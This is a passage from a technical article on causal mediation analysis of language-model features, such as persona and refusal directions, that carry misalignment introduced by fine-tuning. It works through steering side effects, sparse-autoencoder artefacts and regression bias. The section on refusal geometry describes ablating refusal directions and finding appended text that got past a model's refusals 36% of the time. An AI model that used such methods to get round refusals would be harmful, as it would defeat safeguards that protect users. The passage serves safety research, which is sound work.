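The length of w is 1/√(1 − c²), so it grows as the directions become more alike. It is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and about 2.9 for a cosine of 0.94, which Scherbakov and colleagues found between warmth and empathy in one model. Steering with a longer w is likely to disturb more of the model's other features. If steering moves the activation from h to x, the reading along any other direction f changes by f·(x − h). Nguyen and colleagues average the square of this change over many directions and call the result collateral damage. To allow for features that tend to be active together, they estimate it from the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations, which is Σ plus a term for the average activation. When they tested one model on six benchmarks,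 accuracy fell steadily as collateral damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9.

Even if two features' readings are uncorrelated and a researcher can move each one alone, the effect of changing one may depend on the level of the other. Suppose the persona and sarcasm directions are perpendicular, their readings are uncorrelated, and a later layer adds 10 points of misalignment only when both readings are high. Raising the persona reading from low to high then adds 10 points if the sarcasm reading is high and nothing if it is low.

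Conversely, two features can be separately adjustable even if they are correlated or their directions are not perpendicular. Suppose misalignment rises by 6 points per unit of the first reading and 2 points per unit of the second, whatever the other reading's value. Both pairs in the table are then separately adjustable. The researcher can steer along v₁ and v₂ for the perpendicular pair, whose readings are correlated, and along w and its counterpart for the overlapping pair.

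### Woodward's requirement

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2015), the philosopher James Woodward requires any set of causal variables to satisfy "independent fixability", meaning that it must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while setting the others to any of theirs. Total cholesterol, "good" cholesterol and "bad" cholesterol fail this condition as a set of three if the total is the sum of the other two. Nobody can raise the total while holding both parts fixed, so the total has no effect separate from theirs.

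An SAE's full set of latents has a similar problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's SAE had about 131,000 latents for a layer with 4,096 neurons. At most 4,096 readings along directions can vary freely in such a layer, and those determine the rest. A shortlist of 20 latents usually won't have this problem. Any two directions that aren't parallel pass the test at their own layer, because w exists.

The requirement is harder to meet when concepts share parts. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE latents in a small Gemma model when it answered as itself, played an assigned role such as an English teacher or a dog, or wrote a story. At the middle of the three layers studied, 44 latents were present in both the ordinary assistant and the roles, but only 7 in both the assistant and stories. Measures of "assistant identity" and "assigned persona" built from these latents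 would share components, and changing a shared component would change both measures.

Researchers can test whether two features can be set separately by measuring the model's behaviour. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered a model with an "outgoing" direction at a constant strength while varying the strength of a "compassionate" direction. Another model scored the answers for extraversion and agreeableness out of 100. Over five layers, agreeableness ranged from 5.7 points below its baseline to 7.4 above, while extraversion never moved by more than 1.2 points. This is good evidence that compassion can change without much change in extraversion.

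Feng and colleagues used only one strength for the outgoing direction, so their experiment does not show that the two effects are independent. The compassionate direction might have worked differently if the outgoing direction had been stronger or weaker. Testing for independence requires at least two strengths of each direction, as in the four-state table for the persona feature. Feng and colleagues also chose a fairly easy pair. Their directions for nervousness and carelessness overlapped, so that pair would have been a harder test.

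### Right angles and refusal

A change that leaves the second reading unaltered at one layer can still alter it at a later layer. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example in the directions that control refusal, where an assistant model declines a harmful request. Earlier work had suggested that each model has a single refusal direction, the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for other directions that would make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when ablated. Ablating a direction means subtracting the activation's component along it, which sets the reading to zero.

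In one experiment, researchers trained a new refusal direction r at right angles to the original direction v. Ablating v cannot immediately change an activation h's component along r, because r·(h − v(v·h)) = r·h when r·v = 0. But when they ablated either direction throughout the model on 128 harmful requests, the activations in later layers pointed less strongly along the other. Each layer computes its output from the altered activations it receives, and that computation need not keep perpendicular directions separate.

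Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet this standard if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. When they penalized violations of this standard in their search, they still found several directions that controlled refusal. One model answered harmful requests more often when they ablated more of these directions at once, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the original direction alone.

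This is fairly strong evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. But the standard applies only to readings, so two directions could meet it and still interact when a later layer combines them. The search also looked for vectors that affect refusal, and the model may not ordinarily use those vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed the second concern by finding text that, when appended to a harmful request, lowered the reading along one of the new directions. The added text got past the model's refusal 36% of the time.

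They also found groups of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, in which every direction controlled refusal to some degree. If persona directions also come in such groups, showing that one of them controls misalignment would not show that it is the only one that does, or that it is the one fine-tuning changed.

### Testing features against known concepts

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a model's features should represent, so it is hard to tell whether a method has separated them correctly. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, got around this by generating text with known labels. They wrote a grammar that produced 382,459 training sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Each sentence had labels for four concepts:

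- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: science, news, fantasy or other

In one study, researchers could set the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment anywhere from 0 to 1 by including some kinds of sentence more often. They trained several types of SAE, as well as linear probes, on the activations that these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

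The concepts looked well separated on correlational tests. Most SAE latents helped predict only one concept, and a simple classifier could recover every concept from the latents almost perfectly. Probes matched the labels more closely than SAEs did at correlations up to 0.9, though the probes' scores began to fall above 0.5. The main weakness was that each concept was spread over many latents. Adding latents to a classifier generally stopped helping much after about ten.

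Mueller and colleagues then steered the models. For each value of a concept, such as "science", they took the latent whose activation correlated with it best and set that latent to five times its maximum activation. Probes on the final layer measured how much the log-odds of every value changed. They summarised the results with two ratios:

- Selectivity is a latent's effect on its own target divided by the sum of its effects on the other concepts' values.
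- Independence is the effect on a target of its own latent divided by the sum of the effects on it of the other concepts' latents.

The scores below are averages for SAEs whose training data had a correlation of 0.1. Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents, and shift SAEs are trained on differences between pairs of sentences.

| SAE type | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
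|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects added together were larger than the intended effect. Each target had seven to nine values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that a typical unrelated value moved about half as far as the target. Some individual latents did much better, with scores above 1. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 did not consistently lower the scores. For the Top-K SAE, average selectivity fell to 0.53 in Pythia but rose to 0.67 in Gemma.

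The probes probably did not cause the side effects, since they performed at chance on concepts other than their own. However, the steering was very strong and the sentences were much simpler than ordinary text, so the size of the side effects may not carry over to a fine-tuning study. The result shows that steering a latent can change several concepts even when the latent predicts only one.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sums predicted the combined effects with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Each latent affected several concepts, but its effect hardly depended on the other latent, so a test for interaction alone would have missed the side effects.

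Effects that add up in log-odds may not add up in the rate of misaligned answers. Suppose a model is misaligned 1% of the time and each of two features adds 2 to the log-odds. Either feature alone raises the rate to about 7%, a gain of 6 points. Both together raise it to about 36%, a gain of 35 points. The interaction is large in percentage points but zero in log-odds, so the researcher has to test for it on the same scale that the mediation analysis uses for the outcome.

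### How sparse autoencoders create dependence

Some of the dependence between latents comes from the SAE rather than the model. In feature splitting, an SAE spreads one concept over several latents, as it did in Mueller and colleagues' experiment. A researcher who puts one of the ten latents in the table measures only part of the concept. The other nine are probably related to that latent, and some of their effect may be attributed to it.

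Feature absorption occurs when one concept is a special case of another. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to represent US cities but stays inactive on "New York" and "Detroit", which have their own latents. This happens because SAE training penalizes having many active latents. If the New York latent's direction already includes the "US city" component, the SAE can reconstruct the activation with one latent instead of two.

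Absorption can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose one latent is labeled "US cities" and another "New York", and that 30 of 100 tokens are US cities, 10 of them "New York". If both latents matched their labels, their correlation would be about 0.51. If the general latent is inactive on "New York", it is active on only 20 tokens, never together with the specific latent, and the correlation is about −0.17. In a fine-tuning study, the activation of a general persona latent could fall because a latent for one kind of villain was active in its place. Steering with the specific latent would still add the general concept, since its direction includes both the general and the specific concept.

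Feature hedging, by contrast, occurs because the SAE has too few latents to represent all the model's features. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. When the features were active independently of each other, the latent learned only the first. When the second feature was active only alongside the first, and on a fifth of those occasions, the latent learned a mixture whose cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. Mixing in some of the second feature reduced the total reconstruction error. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent learned the first feature minus some of the second.

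One test for hedging in real SAEs adds 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continues training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from that feature. The test compares these movements with those expected by chance. Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer, but no SAE was free of it.

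Changing the SAE's size can't solve both problems, because a wider SAE has less hedging but more absorption. Hedging is particularly awkward for mediation analysis because the second feature has no latent, and therefore no column, so its influence is attributed to the first feature. How the first feature's latent mixes the two also depends on correlations in the SAE's training text, which may differ considerably from those in the fine-tuning study.

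### Using single neurons instead

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Recent evidence suggests that this problem is smaller than they thought, at least for neurons in MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do.

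In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* that about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Cammarata judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

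Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of pointed shapes, which counts as a single meaning only if a meaning can be that broad.

For mediation analysis, neurons have the advantage that no auxiliary network has split or merged them. But two neurons can be correlated even if each responds to only one thing. One neuron might respond only to hostility and another only to sarcasm, and both would be active on a sarcastic insult. They would still be perpendicular, because each neuron has its own position in the list of activations. In the first geometry example above, two perpendicular neurons like these had a correlation of 0.8.

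The finding also does not show that only one neuron performs each function, or that neurons have separate effects. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda is concerned that a neuron with a clear meaning on its own could do something else in combination with others. Examining neurons one at a time would not reveal such an interaction.

### Checks before giving two features separate columns

If two features fail any of the first five checks, the researcher can still combine them into a single mediator and estimate their joint share. The sixth check determines whether the analysis needs an interaction term.

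1. With the model and prompt held fixed, the correlation between the readings is clearly below 1 in size after correction for noise. The data include rows where one reading is high and the other is low.
2. The cosine between the two directions is clearly lower than the cosine between two estimates of the same direction from different sets of texts.
3. If the features are SAE latents, the researcher has looked for other latents that represent the same concept or a special case of it, and has grouped them.
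4. Adding w changes the first reading and leaves the second unchanged at that layer, and the counterpart of w does the reverse. The researcher has also checked later layers, where any change in the second reading may mean that one feature acts through the other.
5. The model still writes coherently with both readings low, both high, and each one high while the other is low.
6. The researcher has measured each feature's effect on the chosen outcome at both a low and a high value of the other, using changes about as large as those that fine-tuning produced.

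## Analysing features one at a time and together

Once two features have separate columns, a researcher can analyse them separately or jointly. Single-mediator analyses fit a separate regression for each feature, with the misalignment score as the outcome and the model and that feature's reading as predictors. A joint analysis fits one regression that includes both readings. If the readings are correlated within each model, the two methods can give very different results. A feature with no effect on the answers can appear to mediate 80% of the fine-tuning effect when the researcher analyses it alone.

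### Where the disagreement comes from

Let M₁ and M₂ be the two readings. Fine-tuning shifts them by a₁ and a₂, and both also vary from prompt to prompt:

M₁ = a₁A + e₁

M₂ = a₂A + e₂

Y = c′A + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂ + error

The residuals e₁ and e₂ are the variation that remains within each model, and their correlation is ρ. We assume for now that they have equal variances and that neither feature affects the other. The total effect is c′ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. A joint analysis estimates b₁ by comparing rows with the same model and the same M₂ but different M₁, so it estimates the indirect effect through M₁ as a₁b₁.

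A single-mediator analysis of M₁ has no column for M₂. Three steps show what it estimates instead.

1. Within one model, a row whose M₁ is one unit above average has an M₂ that is, on average, ρ units above average. So e₂ = ρe₁ + u, where u is the part of e₂ that is uncorrelated with e₁.
2. Since e₁ = M₁ − a₁A, the second reading is M₂ = (a₂ − ρa₁)A + ρM₁ + u.
3. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives Y = [c′ + b₂(a₂ − ρa₁)]A + (b₁ + ρb₂)M₁ + (b₂u + error).

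The last bracket is uncorrelated with both A and M₁, so a regression of Y on A and M₁ recovers the two coefficients in front of it. The slope on M₁ is b₁ + ρb₂, and the estimated indirect effect is:

single-mediator estimate for M₁ = a₁(b₁ + ρb₂)

The indirect effect estimated from the first feature alone exceeds the joint estimate by a₁ρb₂. The estimated direct effect is too low by the same amount, so the estimated total effect is still correct.

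If the residuals have different standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, the general form is:

single-mediator estimate for M₁ = a₁(b₁ + ρ(σ₂/σ₁)b₂)

When M₁ is one unit higher, M₂ tends to be ρσ₂/σ₁ units higher, and each of those units changes the behaviour by b₂. Because the regression omits M₂, its coefficient on M₁ includes that change. Multiplying the coefficient by a₁ then counts the change as part of fine-tuning's effect through M₁.

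The single and joint analyses can differ only if two readings are correlated within each model (ρ ≠ 0). If the readings are correlated just because fine-tuning raised both, ρ = 0 and the analyses agree.

The extra term does not depend on a₂, the shift in the omitted feature. Suppose M₂ measures how hostile the user's prompt is, and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. Let a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1, c′ = 1 and ρ = 0.8. The total effect is 1 and neither feature mediates any of it, but analysing M₁ alone gives an estimated mediated share of 80%. A feature that fine-tuning never moved can therefore distort another feature's estimate, and a shortlist ranked by shift would leave it out.

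### Four numerical cases

In the cases below, a₁ = a₂ = 1, the residual variances are equal, and c′ = 0, so the two features together mediate the whole effect. When the total effect is 1, each estimate is also the proportion mediated.

| Case | b₁, b₂ | ρ | Total effect | Single estimates for M₁, M₂ | Joint estimates for M₁, M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only M₂ acts | 0, 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8, 1 | 0, 1 |
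| Both act equally | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both act equally, negative correlation | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Opposite effects | 1, −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2, −0.2 | 1, −1 |

In the first case, the single analyses give 80% and 100%, while the joint analysis gives 0% and 100%. Returning M₁ to its base-model value would not change the misalignment, though someone who trusted the single analysis of M₁ would expect this to remove most of it.

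In the second case, the single analyses give 90% for each feature and the joint analysis gives 50%. The single estimates add up to 180% in both cases because, with equal shifts and equal variances, they always add up to (1 + ρ) times the effect of the pair. The sum therefore depends on the correlation, not on how the effect divides between the features.

The individual estimates do contain that information. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two single estimates, each divided by its own shift. With equal residual variances:

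b₁ = (s₁ − ρs₂) / (1 − ρ²)

This gives (0.8 − 0.8)/0.36 = 0 for the first case and (0.9 − 0.72)/0.36 = 0.5 for the second. If a paper reports only single-mediator estimates, a reader can still work out the joint ones, provided the paper also gives the shifts, the residual variances and the correlation. However, the conversion magnifies small differences. At a correlation of 0.98, the single-mediator estimates would be 98% and 100% in the first case and 99% and 99% in the second, so a difference of one percentage point would separate a feature that carries none of the effect from one that carries half of it.

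A negative correlation between features makes the estimates too small when each feature is analysed alone. In the third case each feature carries half the effect but appears to carry a tenth, and a researcher might drop both. Feature absorption in a sparse autoencoder can produce such correlations.

### Features with opposite effects

Suppose one unit of Y in the last case is 20 percentage points of misalignment. Fine-tuning raises a persona feature, which adds 20 points, and a caution feature, which removes 20. The two features' readings are positively correlated, perhaps because hostile prompts raise both. Analysing each feature alone then gives 4 points for the persona feature and −4 for the caution feature. Each estimate is a fifth of its true size because it includes part of the other feature's opposite effect.

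The total effect is zero, so a researcher may never look for mediators. *High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis for Generalized Linear Models Using Bayesian Variable Selection* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions and the total looks null. Missing the mediators in a fine-tuned model would be risky, because if later training weakened the caution feature but not the persona feature, up to 20 points of misalignment would appear in a model that had seemed unchanged.

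An estimate can also change sign between the two analyses. In *Misleading health risk information and public health decision-making on digital platforms*, a study of short videos that spread fear about how food is produced, one mediator had an indirect effect of 0.662 when analysed alone and −0.353 when analysed with two others that were highly correlated with it. With b₁ = −0.3, b₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the formulas also give a sign change, from 0.5 alone to −0.3 jointly. A negative joint estimate may reflect a real opposing effect, but it can also result from sampling error or noisy readings.

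### The joint regression and hidden common causes

A joint analysis of any number of features needs one regression for each feature, to estimate how far fine-tuning moved it, and a single regression for the outcome that includes all of them. The indirect effect through the set is:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ

*CHIMA* (2025), a method for data with very many candidate mediators, uses the same sum. The direct effect is the coefficient on A in the outcome regression.

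The formula extends to features that have more influence in one model than in the other. The researcher adds a column for the product of A and the feature, with coefficient d, and aₖbₖ becomes aₖ(bₖ + dₖ). For the persona feature in the four-state table, a is 2, b is 2 and d is 4, so the indirect effect is 2 × (2 + 4) = 12 points, the same as in the table.

The main advantage of the joint regression is that it tolerates an unmeasured common cause of the features. Suppose some unrecorded property of the prompts raises both readings. When M₁ is analysed alone, that property is a confounder, because it raises M₁ and also changes the answers through M₂. Including M₂ in the regression blocks that path.

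Jérolon, Baglietto and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated individuals in *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2020). The treatment raised the first mediator by 4 and the second by 6. Both mediators also depended on a variable U, with coefficients of 2 for the first and 3 for the second, and each had its own independent noise. U and both noise terms had a variance of 1. The outcome rose by 5 per unit of the first mediator, by 4 per unit of the second, and by 10 directly from the treatment, so the treatment's total effect was 54.

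| Indirect effect through | True value | Single analysis, U measured | Single analysis, U unmeasured | Joint analysis, U unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mediator | 20 | 19.4 | 38.4 | 20.0 |
| Second mediator | 24 | 21.6 | 40.9 | 23.2 |
| Both | 44 | – | – | 43.2 |

Without U, the single analyses gave proportions of 72% and 76%, but the true proportions were 37% and 44%. The general formula predicts errors of this size. The mediators' residual variances are 5 and 10 and their covariance is 6, so the second mediator rises by 6/5 = 1.2 units for each unit of the first. The single estimate for the first mediator should be 4 × (5 + 1.2 × 4) = 39.2. The first mediator rises by 6/10 = 0.6 units for each unit of the second, so the single estimate for the second should be 6 × (4 + 0.6 × 5) = 42.

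The joint analysis protects against bias from a common cause only if that cause affects the outcome solely through the mediators in the regression. If a prompt's subject matter also changes the answers by a route other than the two features, both slopes may still be wrong.

### Checking for dependence

The researcher can test whether the features can be analysed one at a time by regressing M₂ on M₁, A and any measured characteristics of the prompts. If M₁ helps to predict M₂ after adjusting for the other variables, the features are dependent and separate analyses will generally give wrong estimates. This holds whether one feature affects the other or both share a cause, which the test cannot distinguish.

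The slope on M₁ in this regression is ρσ₂/σ₁, the same factor that appears in the extra term, so multiplying it by a₁b₂ gives the size of the error. This is more useful than a significance test. With 20,000 independent rows, a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, but it would shift the estimate by only 2% of a₁b₂ if the variances were equal.

### Why proportions can add up to more than 100%

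If neither feature affects the other and their effects on the outcome don't interact, the true indirect effects through each feature add up to the joint effect. In the second numerical case, the indirect effects are 50% each and the joint effect is 100%. Jérolon and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear models with any number of mediators, and note that it does not extend to other models.

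True proportions for several features can exceed 100% in total for three reasons:

1. **Another mediator works in the opposite direction.** If two features add 12 points each and a third removes 4, the total effect is 20 points. The first two mediate 60% each, or 120% together, and the third mediates −20%.
2. **The features affect one another.** If fine-tuning raises sarcasm, which raises the persona feature, which makes answers worse, that path belongs to both features and the sum counts it twice.
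3. **The features interact.** In the earlier log-odds example, misalignment was 1% with neither feature raised, about 7% with one and 36% with both. If fine-tuning raises both, returning either one alone to its base value removes 29 points of a 35-point effect, so each mediates about 83%.

The third example requires neither correlated features nor estimation error. Resetting either feature alone would remove 83% of the effect, and resetting both would remove 100%. The sum of 166% is a problem only if someone reads the two figures as shares of a single total.

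Estimates from separate regressions can also add up to more than 100% because of the confounding in the derivation above. In the first two numerical cases, no feature works in the opposite direction, neither feature affects the other and there is no interaction, but the estimates add up to 180% because the regressions omit a cause that the features share. A sum above 100% is therefore a sign that the single estimates are not separate shares, but it does not identify the reason.

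Single estimates can be misleading even when they add up to less than 100%. With the negative correlation in the third case, two features carry the entire effect, but their single estimates add up to 20%.

### Testing thousands of candidates one at a time

Despite these problems, single analyses are common when there are too many candidates for an ordinary joint regression. Xu and Chan (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses*, reanalysed a study of 603 men to find which of 484,613 sites on DNA had a chemical modification that mediates the effect of smoking on lung function. With far more sites than men, ordinary regression can't estimate all the slopes at once, and the methods that can are complicated. The same problem arises when analysing an SAE's 131,000 latents with a few thousand prompts.

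Xu and Chan tested each site separately and kept the expected share of false findings to 5%. Their method first discards sites that show no sign of either path, then tests the remainder. It identified 23 sites, compared with 6 when the first stage was skipped.

What counts as a false finding depends on the quantity under test. Xu and Chan work this out for blocks of candidates in which every pair has the same correlation ρ. The single-mediator slope for candidate j, which they call marginal, is then:

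marginal bⱼ = bⱼ + ρ × (sum of b over the other candidates in the block)

The two-feature formula extends to larger blocks by adding a term for each extra neighbour. For example, a block of ten candidates with ρ = 0.3 might contain eight with a slope of 0.2 and two with no effect. Each inactive candidate then has a marginal slope of 0.3 × 8 × 0.2 = 0.48, more than twice the 0.2 effect of an active candidate. The active candidates have marginal slopes of 0.62, so the two kinds look fairly similar.

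When Xu and Chan tested their method on simulated correlated mediators, they counted a candidate as a true mediator if the treatment affected it and its marginal slope was not zero. Among 10,000 candidates, about 100 had real effects along both paths. The marginal definition added 2 to 20 more, depending on block size. These additional candidates had no effect of their own on the outcome, but Xu and Chan counted finding them as a success.

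One defence of single tests is that practitioners often want to know whether a variable is a mediator without considering its joint effect with others. Single tests are reasonable for a first screen, which gives later tests a shortlist, but less suitable for claiming that a particular latent carries a behaviour. Even with a 5% limit on false findings, half the latents on a list could be inactive neighbours of the ones that matter. *CHIMA* instead fits all the candidates together, because single models can mislead when mediators are correlated.

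### The set's share and its division

A joint analysis shows how much of the effect the set carries and how that amount divides among its members. Some work addresses only the set's share. *Regression-based approach for natural direct and indirect relative risk* (2026) treats the mediators as one joint mechanism and does not divide the effect between them. *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* likewise describes the total indirect effect as a way to find out whether the set of mediators transmits the exposure's effect.

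The set's share is usually the more secure result. To see why, rewrite the part of Y that comes from two features:

b₁M₁ + b₂M₂ = ½(b₁ + b₂)(M₁ + M₂) + ½(b₁ − b₂)(M₁ − M₂)

If the two features' readings each have a within-model variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their sum has a variance of 3.6 and their difference a variance of 0.4. The data therefore give a more precise estimate of b₁ + b₂ than of b₁ − b₂. When fine-tuning shifts both features by the same amount a, their combined effect is a(b₁ + b₂), which depends only on the more precisely estimated sum. Sampling error mostly affects the estimate of how much each feature contributes to that effect.

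This advantage shrinks when the shifts differ. If a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.5, slopes of 0 and 1 give the set an effect of 0.5, while slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 give it 1.25. Both pairs of slopes add up to 1, so the researcher needs to know how that sum divides between the two features even to calculate the set's share.

Adding features one at a time doesn't settle how to divide the effect between them either, because the amount each feature adds depends on the order. In the first numerical case, a researcher who starts with M₁ gets 80%, then 100% after adding M₂, so M₂ appears to add 20 points. A researcher who starts with M₂ gets 100% immediately, and M₁ then appears to add nothing.

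Jérolon and colleagues' result for the joint effect doesn't depend on a particular statistical model. To separate out the first mediator's part of that effect, however, they need to know how its value under treatment is related to the second mediator's value without treatment, which is another cross-world combination. They therefore assume that the correlation between the mediators is the same whichever treatment condition each value comes from. This assumption is unnecessary with language models, because the researcher has readings from both models for every prompt.

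Two medical analyses from September 2026 show this in practice. In *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders*, Breunig, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied why the genetic risk for certain immune diseases overlaps with the risk for internalizing disorders, which include depression and anxiety. They tested genetic measures of several immune proteins as mediators. When tested alone, the protein IL-6 accounted for about 92% of the overlap. Four mediators were significant individually, and their shares added up to more than 100%. Breunig and colleagues had already formed two of the four by merging proteins whose genetic correlations were very similar.

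With all four in one model, the set accounted for 100%, with an indirect effect of 0.10 (standard error 0.02). Only one member, a protein called IL-1RA, remained individually significant, at 0.05. For the overlap with ADHD, a set of three mediators accounted for about 94%, and no member was significant. The effect of each set can therefore be estimated fairly clearly, but the effects of its members can't. The results aren't evidence of causation, because the data are genetic correlations and the estimates would be the same if the arrows in the model were reversed.

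The estimated joint share of a set of mediators can also be uncertain. In *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction*, Colhoun, Lincoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial in which 17,604 people with heart disease and excess weight received semaglutide or a placebo. The drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%. The estimated shares of this benefit for 12 possible mediators, each taken separately, added up to 235%. Eight of them, including body weight, waist circumference and blood pressure, had separate shares that added up to 201% but a joint share of only 31.4%. The 95% confidence interval for that joint share ran from −30.1% to 143.6%, so the trial is compatible with the eight mediators explaining all of the benefit or none of it.

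Some point estimates also fell unexpectedly when mediators were combined. Waist circumference alone had a share of 64.0% and body weight alone 19.5%, but their joint share was 12.3%. Adding both to the other six mediators lowered the joint share from 46.0% to 31.4%. Colhoun and colleagues suspect that some patients lost weight because they were already ill, which would make weight loss look less protective than it is. Such illness also affects the outcome through routes other than the measured mediators, so including more of the correlated mediators does not remove the bias.

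## Deciding which features to adjust for

A joint regression divides an effect correctly between two correlated features when neither affects the other. If one causes the other, it can assign zero effect to a feature that accounts for 80% of the total. A researcher therefore needs to know why two features are correlated before adjusting for one to estimate the other's effect.

### Two causal models with identical data

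In the first model, the features share a source:

M₁ = A + e₁

M₂ = A + e₂

Y = M₂

The residuals e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the second model, the features form a chain in which the first causes the second:

M₁ = A + e₁

M₂ = 0.2A + 0.8M₁ + e

Y = M₂

Here e₁ again has variance 1, and e is independent of e₁ with variance 0.36. Substituting the first line of the chain into the second gives M₂ = A + 0.8e₁ + e. The residual of M₂ therefore has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with e₁, as in the first model. If the errors are normally distributed, the two models produce the same distribution of data, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more prompts.

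The effect of returning M₁ to its base-model value in the fine-tuned model depends on how M₁ and M₂ are related. M₂ and Y would not change if M₁ and M₂ only shared a source. If M₁ and M₂ were instead linked in a chain, M₂ would fall from 1 to 0.2 on average, and Y would fall too.

| | Shared source | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Effect through the two features together | 1 | 1 |
| Whole effect through M₁ | 0 | 0.8 |
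| Part of that effect that avoids M₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Single-mediator estimate for M₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Joint estimate for M₁ | 0 | 0 |

In the chain, M₁ changes the answers only by changing M₂. The joint regression compares rows with the same M₂, and these rows have the same Y whatever their M₁. The regression therefore estimates only the effect of M₁ that bypasses M₂, which is correctly zero but is the wrong estimate of M₁'s total effect. This mistake, in which holding a variable fixed removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure, is called over-adjustment.

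The single-mediator estimate of 0.8 is correct under the chain model but not under the shared-source model. Mixtures of the two models also fit. For instance, M₁ could raise M₂ by 0.3 per unit, with a shared source supplying the rest of the correlation. The whole effect through M₁ would then be 0.3. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, state that when two mediators may share an unmeasured cause, the data contain no information about the effect of one on the other. Setting M₁ directly would show how much it affects M₂, but a researcher with only readings has to get the causal order from somewhere else.

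### What the layers reveal about order

A language model's architecture determines some of that order. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, at the same token and earlier ones. While the model reads a fixed prompt, a feature at layer 10 can therefore affect a feature at layer 20, but not the other way round. The two features could still be correlated because something before layer 10 affects them both, rather than because one affects the other, so both of the models above remain possible.

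Two features read at the same token and the same point within a layer can't affect each other there, so they can't form a causal chain. Earlier features may still be common causes of both. The point within the layer matters because, in most models, a layer's attention heads run before its MLP neurons and can affect them.

Including a column for the same feature at each of several layers can easily over-adjust. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so much of a persona reading at layer 10 is still present at layer 20. If the table has both columns, the regression will tend to attribute the effect to the later one, because it contains the earlier reading's influence and anything added in between. A small coefficient for layer 10 would then be poor evidence that the feature did nothing there.

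Once the model starts writing, a feature in a later layer can affect one in an earlier layer. A feature at layer 20 can influence which token the model produces, and the model then processes that token through layer 10 at the next step. If a researcher averages a feature from each layer over a whole answer, each feature can affect the other's average.

For readings on a prompt, a linear analysis of the whole effect through one feature M needs two regressions:

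1. Regress M on A alone. The slope a is the full shift in M, including any change that reaches M through earlier features.
2. Regress Y on A, M, the earlier features and the correlated features at the same layer. Leave out the later features. The slope on M is b.

The indirect effect is ab, and the direct effect is the total effect minus ab. The coefficient on A in the second regression is not the direct effect, because it omits the effect of fine-tuning that passes through the earlier features but not through M.

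In the chain, this gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for M₁ and 1 × 1 = 1 for M₂. Both figures are correct, and they add up to 1.8 because the path through both features counts towards each. The method fails if M and the answers have a common cause that isn't in the second regression. For example, with a shared source and M₂ at a later layer, it would still give 0.8 for M₁ unless that regression included the source.

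### The set, the sequence and the separate paths

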